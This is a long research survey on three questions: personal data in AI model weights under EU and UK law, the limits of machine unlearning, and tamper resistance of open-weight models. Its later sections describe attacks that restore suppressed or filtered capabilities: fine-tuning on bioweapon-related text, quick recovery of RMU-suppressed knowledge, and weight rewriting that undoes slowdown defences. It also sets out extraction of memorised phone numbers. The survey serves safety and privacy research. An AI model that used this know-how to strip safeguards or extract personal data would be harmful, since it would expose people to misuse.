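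The ruling probably makes less difference for language models than it seems to. Deloitte received codes that were useless without the key, but a model that has memorised a web page about Anna may reproduce her name and address together, which anyone can read without a key. A recipient has a stronger case than the developer that the model is anonymous, because without the training data it may be unable to tell memorised facts from invented ones. That argument works only if the recipient has no other way to check them.

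The draft also rules out some ways a company might use the ruling to avoid the GDPR. A firm that processes data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the other's perspective, so a cloud company that hosts weights on a developer's instructions must treat them as personal data if they are personal for the developer. And if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data becomes indirectly personal for the holder too. This matters for published models, because anyone can obtain them.

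In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal went further than the Board's reading, because information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A company could then regard a model as anonymous if the company itself could not extract personal data from it, even if it expected to give the model to a more capable partner. The Board's July 2026 draft still uses the existing definition.

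### Expectations in Britain

Britain's version of the GDPR uses a similar definition, and its regulator has accepted since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. On 8 October 2026 the regulator, long known as the ICO, published expectations for developers of generative AI. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these cover transparency, the lawful basis for training, people's rights, personal data in models, and sensitive categories of data such as health. Jameson finds that they broadly agree with the EU's guidance but differ on practical detail and on the documents a developer must keep.

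Privacy Laws & Business reported in *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* that ten developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed their practices or promised to. Anthropic now explains to people who don't use its products why it processes personal data at each stage of development. Apple said it would document its purposes and the filters it uses to exclude data. Such changes give people more information about training, but they don't show that the finished weights are anonymous.

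The regulator also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. Sensitive data is one example of the difficulty. Large-scale web scraping is likely to collect some, but Jameson points out that none of the GDPR's exceptions for such data fits model development neatly. A developer whose model is not anonymous may therefore hold health data without clear permission, which gives developers a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous.

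### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, two first-instance courts in copyright cases reached opposite conclusions on a related question within a week of each other.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's models to reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word. OpenAI argued that its models had learned patterns and did not store particular texts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights represent them only as probabilities.

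The High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy. She found, on the evidence in the case, that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one.

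The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since the Munich judges could see the lyrics in the model's output, while the London judge had no comparable proof that the model stored Getty's pictures. Courts have to decide separately for each model and each work whether the weights contain a copy, since the same model may have memorised one book and not another.

Neither ruling decides whether a model is anonymous. A model can hold a complete song without holding anything private about anyone. It can also reveal Anna's diagnosis in words that match no sentence in its training data, and that output would be personal data but not a copy. However, the Munich judgment does weaken the argument that weights cannot contain information because they are only probabilities.

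### Applying the test to one model

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight language model on web pages that give the names, towns and phone numbers of a million private individuals. The developer leaves out the pages about another 10,000 people as a comparison group. After training, it picks 10,000 of the million at random and asks the model 100 times for each person's phone number, giving their name and town. The model gives the right number at least once for 40 of them, and for nobody in the comparison group.

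A success rate of 0.4% suggests that about 4,000 of the million people are affected. For 12 of the 40, the model gives the right number in more than half of its answers, while in the comparison group it never gives any number more than five times. An attacker who sees the same number repeatedly can therefore be fairly sure that it is right. If an answer costs a hundredth of a cent, an attack on one person costs one cent. Anyone can download the model, including people whom European law doesn't effectively restrain. This model is not anonymous, even if the attack fails for the other 99.6% of people.

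The remaining 28 cases are less clear because the right phone number appears only once or twice among dozens of wrong ones. In an example from the EDPB's draft, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right with significant confidence, but can't tell which one except by guessing. The Board considers that technique ineffective. But an attacker could check the phone numbers by calling them, so the exception would help the developer only if checking were difficult.

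Now suppose the developer deletes the phone numbers it can find, retrains the model, and gets no correct answers for the same 10,000 people. By the 3/n rule, the share of people affected is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which could still be 300 people in a million. The opinion requires the likelihood to be insignificant for *any* person. A low average doesn't establish this, because extraction might succeed every time for a few people.

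The developer has an advantage over most testers because it holds the training data and doesn't need to sample. Testing all million people would take 100 million answers, which would cost €10,000 at the same price. Even if that turned up nothing, the developer's search could have missed some people, and the test would not cover facts other than phone numbers or attacks the developer had not tried. An authority could reasonably accept these results for a narrow model with a known list of people. But for a model trained on trillions of words from the web, nobody has a complete list of the people or of the facts about them.

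Keeping the original model on the developer's own servers, behind a filter that removes phone numbers, would protect those numbers from ordinary users. The weights would still not be anonymous for the developer, who could extract the numbers. The opinion also requires the developer to consider what happens if the model leaks.

Private training would give the best evidence. An attacker who has to guess seven digits has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding by luck in 100 guesses. With an ε of 2 for each *person*, including Anna's data could raise that chance to at most about 7 in 100,000, ignoring δ, whatever the attack. A regulator could well call that insignificant. The same ε for each *sequence* would not support this conclusion if Anna's number appeared on 20 different pages.

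## Whether a model can be made to forget data as if it had never seen it

Suppose Anna asks a developer to remove her data from a trained model. Deleting her pages from the training set doesn't change the weights, and nobody can identify which part of the weights came from them. The developer can train a new model without the pages. Research on unlearning looks for ways to get the same result with less computation, and the best-known impossibility theorem in the field is about one family of these methods.

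### Retraining as the standard

*Position* gives the strict form of retrain equivalence. Train is the training procedure, D is the training data, and F is the *forget set*, the data to remove.

> Unlearning is exact if, for every D and F, the model it produces has the same probability distribution as Train(D without F).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even two retrained models will have different weights. Looser versions allow the distributions to differ by a stated amount. Yu and colleagues instead compare predictions, and accept an unlearned model if the average squared difference between its predictions and a retrained model's is below a chosen tolerance.

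Retraining from scratch without the data trivially meets the definition. A developer can handle many deletion requests in one run, but each run may take months for a large model.

Even retraining a model without certain data guarantees less than people tend to expect, because the model can still produce or infer similar content from the data that remains. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though the only pictures of him in its training data were personal photographs. Similarly, a model retrained without Anna's records might infer something about her health from the records of similar people if a user supplies her age and address.

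### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning is easy when a model depends on the data only through a few sums, which is how Cao and Yang's original 2015 method worked. If the model is the average income of 1,000 people, the developer can remove Anna's data by subtracting her income from the total and dividing by 999. This doesn't work for a neural network, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. If Anna's data changed the weights at step 10, it influenced every later step, and subtracting the change made at step 10 leaves those later effects in place.

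*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) describes a way to avoid this. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 shards, putting each record in exactly one. It trains a separate model on each shard, with no information passing between the models, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete a record, it retrains only the model whose shard contained that record, which is 5% of the work. It can save more work by adding each shard's data in slices during training and storing the weights before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the weights stored just before the slice that contains the record.

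The result is exact only in comparison with a sharded system trained without the record. Each of the 20 models sees a twentieth of the data, so the whole system may be less accurate than one model trained on everything. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), accuracy holds up on simple tasks, but complex ones need additions such as transfer learning, which starts from an already trained model. The guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

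The saving also disappears when the data to delete is scattered across shards (*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, 2024). If 30 passages mention Anna and the developer assigned them at random to 20 shards, they will fall in about 16 shards on average. A developer who can predict which records people will want deleted can arrange the shards accordingly (*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, 2022), but sharding has to happen before training, so it is too late for a finished model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) finds that work on language models mostly applies sharding to later fine-tuning, sometimes by training small add-ons on separate parts of the data.

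Another exact method replays the training run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at every step, and saves checkpoints of the weights. To delete some examples, the system goes back to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the run, replacing them with blanks that contribute nothing to training. On a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay produced weights that matched, bit for bit, those from a separate run without the deleted examples. The two runs shared most of their code, so the match doesn't rule out a mistake common to both. The experiment also started from a model that others had already trained, so it could delete only what the logged run had added.

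Replaying takes almost as long as training unless the deleted examples came late. If m examples lie at random positions in the run, the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of it on average, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first of them, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Deleting 1,013 examples from the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

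The same experiments show that the standard is ambiguous. On a smaller model, Abdullah X also tried dropping the deleted examples from their batches and, separately, repacking the remaining examples into new batches. Both procedures trained on the same remaining data as the replay but ended with different weights from it. "The model trained without Anna's data" can therefore refer to more than one model unless someone specifies the training procedure.

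### Certified unlearning

Certified methods edit the existing weights and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. The usual guarantee applies the inequality from differential privacy to the unlearned and retrained models, instead of to models trained on two datasets. The inequality has to hold in both directions.

One way to make a model forget data is to prove that its edited weights lie within some distance r of the weights that retraining without the data would have produced, and then add noise to hide the remaining difference. If the developer adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 10r to each weight, and would have added the same noise after retraining, an observer who initially considers editing and retraining equally likely can guess correctly which one was used at most 52% of the time.

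The difficulty is proving r. If the training error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, removing one record shifts that point by an amount that mathematicians can bound. A deep network's error has no such simple shape. Some recent methods give guarantees for neural networks, but certified methods generally need more than the forget set. Yu and colleagues list some that need access to the remaining data or its distribution, and others that put conditions on the original training. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all certified methods were developed for models such as classifiers and don't carry over directly to generative models. A developer who uses a certified method where its assumptions fail may still get good results, but loses the guarantee.

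Differentially private training also provides certified unlearning at the same ε, with no change to the weights, because training with and without any one record already gives nearly the same distribution of models. For VaultGemma, though, this guarantee covers only single sequences of text, not everything about a person.

| Method | What the developer needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The remaining data and a full training run | Exact |
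| Sharding | Separate models from the start | Exact, compared with sharded training |
| Replay | A full log and a checkpoint from before the data appeared | Exact, compared with the logged run |
| Certified editing | Usually the remaining data or special training, plus conditions on the training error | Approximate, with a stated ε and δ |
| Local methods | Only the weights and the data to forget | None |

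### The theorem about local methods

Developers of large language models mostly use the methods in the last row, because they need little compute and work on any finished model. The simplest is *gradient ascent*, which adjusts the model's weights to make it worse at predicting the forget set. Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent cannot achieve retrain equivalence for every training history.

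The theorem is about linear regression with more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data about equally well, and the order of training decides which one the model ends up with. One model is trained on dataset A and then dataset B, while a second is trained on B and then A. Each stage of training penalizes moving far from the previous weights. Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

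A model with a single weight w shows what happens next. Suppose the example to forget has input 1 and correct answer y, so the model's error is (w − y)². Gradient ascent moves w away from y, and with a step size of 0.05 each step multiplies w − y by 1.1. If two models start 0.01 apart, they are 0.011 apart after one step and 1.17 apart after 50, whatever y is. They can't both be within 0.5 of the same retrained weight. With many weights, the same thing happens in every direction that affects predictions on the forget set:

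> average squared difference in predictions after t steps ≥ C × (1 + ρ)^(2t), once t is large enough

Here C depends on how much the two models differed in those directions at the start, and ρ is positive and grows with the step size.

Two features of the proof limit what it shows. First, it is about long runs, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient ascent wrecks a model if it runs for long. In the one-weight example, w keeps moving away from y, so even a single model would eventually leave any fixed target. Second, the proof gives both models the same target, although the result of retraining in stages would also depend on the order. If each model had its own target, retrained in its own order, the two targets would stay a fixed distance apart while the models kept separating. The conclusion would then still hold for long runs, but it might not for short ones.

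It is still sound to say that unlearning has to bring two models with different histories together if they are supposed to reach the same target. Retraining does this by discarding the old weights, whereas gradient ascent pushes the models apart.

To test whether a model's training history affects unlearning within a few steps, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. Each model learned four datasets in sequence: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The researchers trained four versions of each model, which differed only in whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then made every version unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two related methods. The effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by over 20% between versions of the same model.

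Models forgot most slowly what they had learned last. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In another experiment, a model learned refusals and two wordings of the same harmful answers, in six different orders. In four of those orders, unlearning one wording did not also make the other less likely.

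These experiments show that the outcome depends on the training history. They compare the versions only with one another, so they don't measure how far any version was from a retrained model.

Yu and colleagues say their work does not address methods that use the remaining data, methods that change the original training to make later unlearning possible, or certified procedures with more access to the model or the data. Every other row of the table falls into one of these three categories. They summarise the result as saying that a method can have only two of three properties: retrain equivalence, using only the forget set, and working without knowledge of the training history. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has neither the training data nor the history, so the theorem is a serious obstacle for them, but the original developer can avoid it by keeping records.

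### What weights and logs can prove

Even if the developer retrains the model without her data, Anna has no obvious way to check. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that she cannot tell from the weights, because training with or without her data could have produced the same ones.

Training usually averages the weight changes computed from a small batch of examples. If Anna's example would raise a weight by 3 and another example would raise it by 1, the weight rises by 2. Two other people's examples that would raise it by 2.5 and 1.5 give the same new weight. A developer can therefore go through its training log and replace every batch that included Anna with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect. The model's weights don't change, but the log is now of a training run without her.

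An inspector who repeats each logged step will accept the forged log if the substitutes are close enough. The inspector has to allow some tolerance because different chips round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist under realistic assumptions about how developers collect data, and they found some for standard models and datasets. They don't establish how much tolerance an inspector needs, so a stricter check might catch a particular forgery.

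They conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined if it means only that the weights resemble those of a retrained model, since a developer could meet that definition by doing nothing. The definition in *Position* avoids this objection because it describes what a procedure does across all its possible outcomes. But the procedure then has to be audited, even for certified methods, because a certificate doesn't apply if the developer ran a different procedure.

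The weights can still provide evidence against a developer's claim to have removed someone's data. If a model keeps outputting an unusual sentence that appeared only on Anna's page, she has good reason to think that it still contains her data, but she learns very little if it doesn't output the sentence.

A stronger check would use the cryptographic proofs of training that some researchers have built for small models and for fine-tuning. The developer would commit to a dataset without Anna's pages and select the batches using random numbers from an outside source, so it couldn't pick convenient batches to replace the ones that contained her pages. The developer could still leave a lightly edited copy of her page in the dataset, and the proof couldn't show that it had destroyed the old model.

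### An audit that the provider runs

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: how well the model forgets, how well it keeps its other knowledge, whether an outsider can tell from its answers which records it has unlearned, and whether the provider can demonstrate the deletion. The third criterion matters because a strange answer about Anna may reveal that she asked for her data to be deleted.

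For the fourth criterion, the provider calculates how much less probable each answer in the data is under the unlearned model than under the original. If this drop is reliably larger for the requested records than for the rest, the method counts as auditable. In the main comparison, which used questions about fictional authors, none of the eleven methods met all four criteria. Four met three, and only one of the eleven preserved enough of the model's other knowledge.

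Tiwary and colleagues propose two additions. One trains the unlearned model further to widen the drop on requested records. The other hides the drop from users by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. With these additions, almost all the audit scores on the fictional authors rose nearly to the maximum, and outsiders could hardly tell which records the models had unlearned. On a benchmark of news articles, however, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

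An outsider can conclude very little from such an audit score. Computing it requires both models and the private data, so Anna has to trust the provider's figure. An independent auditor with full access could recompute it, and would learn that the provider had singled out Anna's records and made one of its models assign them a lower probability. That would be useful evidence that the provider had acted on her request, but not of retrain equivalence. A provider can raise the score by training on it directly, as the first addition does, and a properly retrained model might show hardly any drop in probability for a fact that other pages also contain.

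The complete system is even further from deletion, because the model that learned Anna's data still writes the answers. If the first draft and three more all fail the test, the system releases the one that came closest to passing. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights might use the widened gap to extract the data that people wanted deleted, so the method is unsuitable for open-weight models. They also accept that even retraining from scratch cannot show an outside observer that a model has unlearned the data.

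The forgetting score can also reward a false answer. The original model had learned that a fictional geologist teaches at the University of Karachi. In one sample answer, the complete system said she had no ties to any educational institution. This counts as a success because the original details are missing, but the same answer about a real person would be a new falsehood.

### Several goals under one name

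Researchers use "unlearning" for all of this work, and also for methods that make a model refuse a question, give a replacement answer or lose a dangerous ability. Bogen and colleagues divide the goals into *removal* of the influence of particular training data and *suppression* of particular outputs, and neither achieves the other. They point out that an output filter usually needs information about what Spiderman looks like to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains that information.

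*Position* proposes reserving the term "machine unlearning" for removal, judged against a model retrained without the data. In its example, a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's AI. If the company later blocks answers to the specific problems in that data, the model will pass a test limited to those problems but keep the general skill it gained. A model that matched retraining would lose whatever part of that skill came from the unauthorised data.

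Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, consider full retraining generally infeasible for large language models. Their working goal is that the model should no longer memorise the forget set but should preserve everything else. This goal is more convenient than retrain equivalence, but it also differs in substance, since it would let the company keep the skill. *Position* replies that difficulty doesn't change what a claim means. A developer who can't retrain can compare the model with a checkpoint saved before the data came in, or with a smaller retrained model, and state which comparison was used.

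TOFU, the set of questions about fictional authors, originally came with a retrained model for comparison. *Position* finds that several later papers left that model out and counted any failure to give the original answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would do well on such a test.

Even so, *Position* accepts "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each paper states which goal it addresses and tests for that goal.

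## Whether a removed capability stays removed when others can retrain the model

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough data and computing power can restore a missing capability or train a new model from scratch. Proud and Fram (2026) conclude in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that a developer can make recovery expensive but cannot prevent it.

Tamper resistance is therefore the minimum effort needed to bring the capability back to a stated level. Researchers measure it in training steps, tokens of training text or dollars of computing time, and usually leave out the cost of collecting the text. This effort has an upper limit, because an attacker won't do more work than it takes to train a new model or download a comparable one that never had the safeguard.

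When an attack restores a removed capability, it sets an upper bound on the effort needed, but a failed attack shows only that one method failed. Retrain equivalence doesn't guarantee that the capability is hard to restore, because a model trained from scratch without the dangerous texts meets that standard perfectly and may still learn them quickly.

### Refusing, suppressing and never having learned

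A model may fail to answer because it refuses, because someone has suppressed the relevant knowledge, or because it never learned the answer. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, studied refusal and suppression using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to refuse 159 geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and it refused all of them. They then had a weaker model propose answers (Toronto, Vancouver, Ottawa) and asked the refusing model whether each one was right. When the list included the correct answer, the refusing model picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% before the refusal training. The 90.8% figure makes the evidence that the model kept its knowledge look stronger than it is, because over all 159 questions the weaker model's own most common suggestion was correct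 slightly more often than the refusing model's choice.

Proud and Fram's evidence on suppression is clearer. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) pushes a model's internal activity on a topic towards a random direction. In the eight runs that edited the deepest layer, accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to 47–60%, but yes-or-no questions still elicited the right answer for every fact tested. In five runs, Proud and Fram also suppressed the ability to write Perl programs without much damage to other skills. All five models regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

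Recovery is this fast because the attacker only has to undo a small change. An attacker would have to teach the material to a model that never learned it.

### Training without the dangerous texts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list drawn from papers relevant to biological weapons. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

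The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general ability.

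The researchers then attacked their own models by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as the best of these. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one leading earlier safeguard but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

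A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. A safeguard that disrupts how the model processes the topic helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for inclinations, since models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic.

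O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and according to a later paper on protein models, the computing for one run costs about $50. The text used for retraining may cost much more. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

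### Filtering words instead of documents

Document filters miss short passages in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from these passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as the unwanted subject, because models of this size have no dangerous abilities to measure. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank replaced them.

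Replacing medical tokens in the training data with blanks left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

The 7,000-fold figure applies to the model at release, and the training needed to restore the knowledge grew far less. Rathi and Radford trained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with blanks needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. But larger models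 of every kind needed less retraining relative to their original training, and Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

### Pushing the subject out during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models against the unwanted subject, medicine, while the models learned everything else. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model's general abilities, but here the ordinary steps limited that damage.

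The table gives the number of tokens of medical papers, in millions, that each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

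At the largest model size, restoring the capability took 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone, but the base was very small. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's training data, and the attacks tried overcame every method in the table. DETER's advantage was also smaller on medical questions than on medical papers. By the end of a longer attack, the token-filtered models were as hard to restore on the questions as DETER's.

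The ratios depend heavily on the set-up. Token filtering needed about twice as many tokens as document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, but almost nine times as many in Rathi and Radford's, which were less than twice the size. Glarou and Jaggi also trained only one model per setting and used weaker suppression at the largest size, so the steep rise in the last column is a promising trend but doesn't establish a general rule.

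### Protein models and the price of an attack

In biology, the most worrying models may be specialised ones, which are small and usually open-weight. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and how mutations affect them, but their predictions for other proteins hardly differed. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster.

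The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences and measured how much computing they needed to catch up with the unfiltered ones. Catching up took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) for models with 150 million weights, between 4.1 and 4.6 for those with 650 million, and between 14 and 24 for those with 3 billion. At 3 billion weights, the computing time would cost $47 to $79 to rent and amounts to at most about 0.4% of what the original training used.

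In Maiwald and colleagues' study, the share of the original training needed for recovery rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that it fell. Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of training text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result establishes how much retraining a model a thousand times larger would need. The sequences were also mostly public, so an attacker would avoid the expense that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would be an obstacle.

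### Slowing down the attacker's training

Another family of defences leaves the model's knowledge intact and tries to slow further training. Suppose the error depends on two weights, u and v, and equals ½(1,000,000u² + v²). Each training step with step size η multiplies u by 1 − 1,000,000η and v by 1 − η. If η is more than 0.000002, u grows without limit and training fails. Just below that limit, v needs about 500,000 steps to shrink to a third of its value. One very steep direction therefore slows learning in all the others.

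In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a defence that adds such steep directions without noticeably changing the model's answers. When the defence was set strong enough, ordinary attempts to retrain the model made it collapse. They also proved that someone who understands the defence can undo it. The proof concerns a layer's *stretch factor*, the most by which it can lengthen its input.

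If the largest stretch factor in a network of n layers is M, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers can reduce it to M^(1/k) without changing what the network computes.

If the defence's strength, M, is a million, an attacker who doubles the number of layers reduces it to a thousand, and one who triples them reduces it to a hundred. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to the size of the model, while the defender has to multiply M to keep up. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing a defence of strength 100,000 took about four times as many weights as the defended model had. Making the defence a hundred times stronger raised this only to ten times, and each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

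A companion theorem shows that a defence can create unlimited steepness only through the weight matrices, if the inputs are bounded and the network's other parts don't amplify signals much. Together the theorems show that defences that only slow training down can't provide security, though they can still stop a well-meaning user from removing a safeguard by accident. The theorems don't directly cover filtering, which changes what the model learns.

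The February paper also tested existing methods at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. It counted an attack as successful once the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the highest rate, attacks on nine unlearning methods applied to an 8-billion-weight Llama model succeeded after 20 to 66 steps on average. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted 126 steps. At a third of the highest rate, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps. These results are only loosely comparable with the original 10,000-step result, because O'Brien and colleagues scored only questions that models could not easily guess. They do show that the number of steps an attack needs depends heavily on the learning rate, which the attacker can choose.

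### Why missing information is not enough

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in October that a model containing no information about a subject is not necessarily slow to learn it. They define recovery time as the number of training steps an attack needs to bring the error below a chosen level. A certificate is a lower bound on that time, calculated from something measured on the released model. They ask whether such a bound can be calculated from *mutual information*, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

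The counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. The input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the right answer is X itself, and the model's output is a × X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs zero for every input, and its output contains no information about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes the model right every time. This shows that no certificate based on information alone can guarantee for every model that relearning takes more than one step.

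The same lack of information can also occur in a model that the attack fails to retrain. Suppose the output is a × b × X, and compare a model with a = 0 and b = 1 to one with a = 0 and b = 0. Both output zero for every input before the attack. One step again makes the first model perfect. In the second, the slope is zero with respect to both a and b, so the same attack never changes either of them.

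The example is deliberately easy, because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. When a language model was not trained on text about a virus, its input rarely contains the missing facts. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee but leaves open whether filtering makes recovery slow in practice.

### What this means for *Deep Ignorance*

To test the point on real models, Rosati and colleagues took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote the weights to make versions that give the same answers but respond differently to training. This needs no data and almost no computation. They then trained each version three times on WMDP-Bio, for 293 steps each time.

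| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training data | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training data, the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model took 225 steps to reach 60%, compared with 150 for the filtered model as released, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous text. A difference in recovery speed between two models therefore does not reliably measure how much knowledge a filter kept out.

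The October paper's introduction goes further and calls the earlier results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written, but the figures don't support that. On held-out data, which is the better test of whether a model has learned a subject, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind. That gap may be due to chance, since there were three runs with a spread of up to five points. The paper also compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form. By the paper's own reasoning, an attacker would use the fastest form available, so a fair test would speed up both.

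The experiment also did not repeat the 10,000-step attack or compare filtering with safeguards added after training. That comparison was the basis of the claim that filtering lasts more than ten times as long. Rewriting may speed up attacks on those safeguards too. In a single run on a small model, it cut the number of steps needed for recovery after unlearning from 280 to 25. Rewriting leaves the filtered models' answers unchanged, so it is not in dispute that they lacked the filtered knowledge at release. The paper is more measured in its closing discussion than in its introduction, and accepts there that filtering can still be useful.

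In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues claimed that their models resisted particular attacks, and that claim stands. They also wrote that other attacks would probably get more out of the models than the ones they had tried. The experiment does not support treating 10,000 steps as a minimum for all attackers.

### What would support a certificate of cost

Proud and Fram state what a developer would have to show. In words, it is roughly this:

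> The model's score on the dangerous task stays below a stated threshold after any attack within budget B, however the model is then questioned, and the safeguard reduces the model's other abilities by no more than a stated amount.

Testing has to include yes-or-no questions and supplied documents, since both have revealed abilities that direct questions missed. It also has to use the same weight precision that people will use when they run the model. When Proud and Fram rounded a retrained model's weights to a common 16-bit format, the model lost 82% of the capability regained through the gentlest attack, because rounding erased the attack's tiny changes to the weights. Attacks with a learning rate ten times higher kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding is no defence, but it can make the capability seem securely removed if the test uses only a weak attack.

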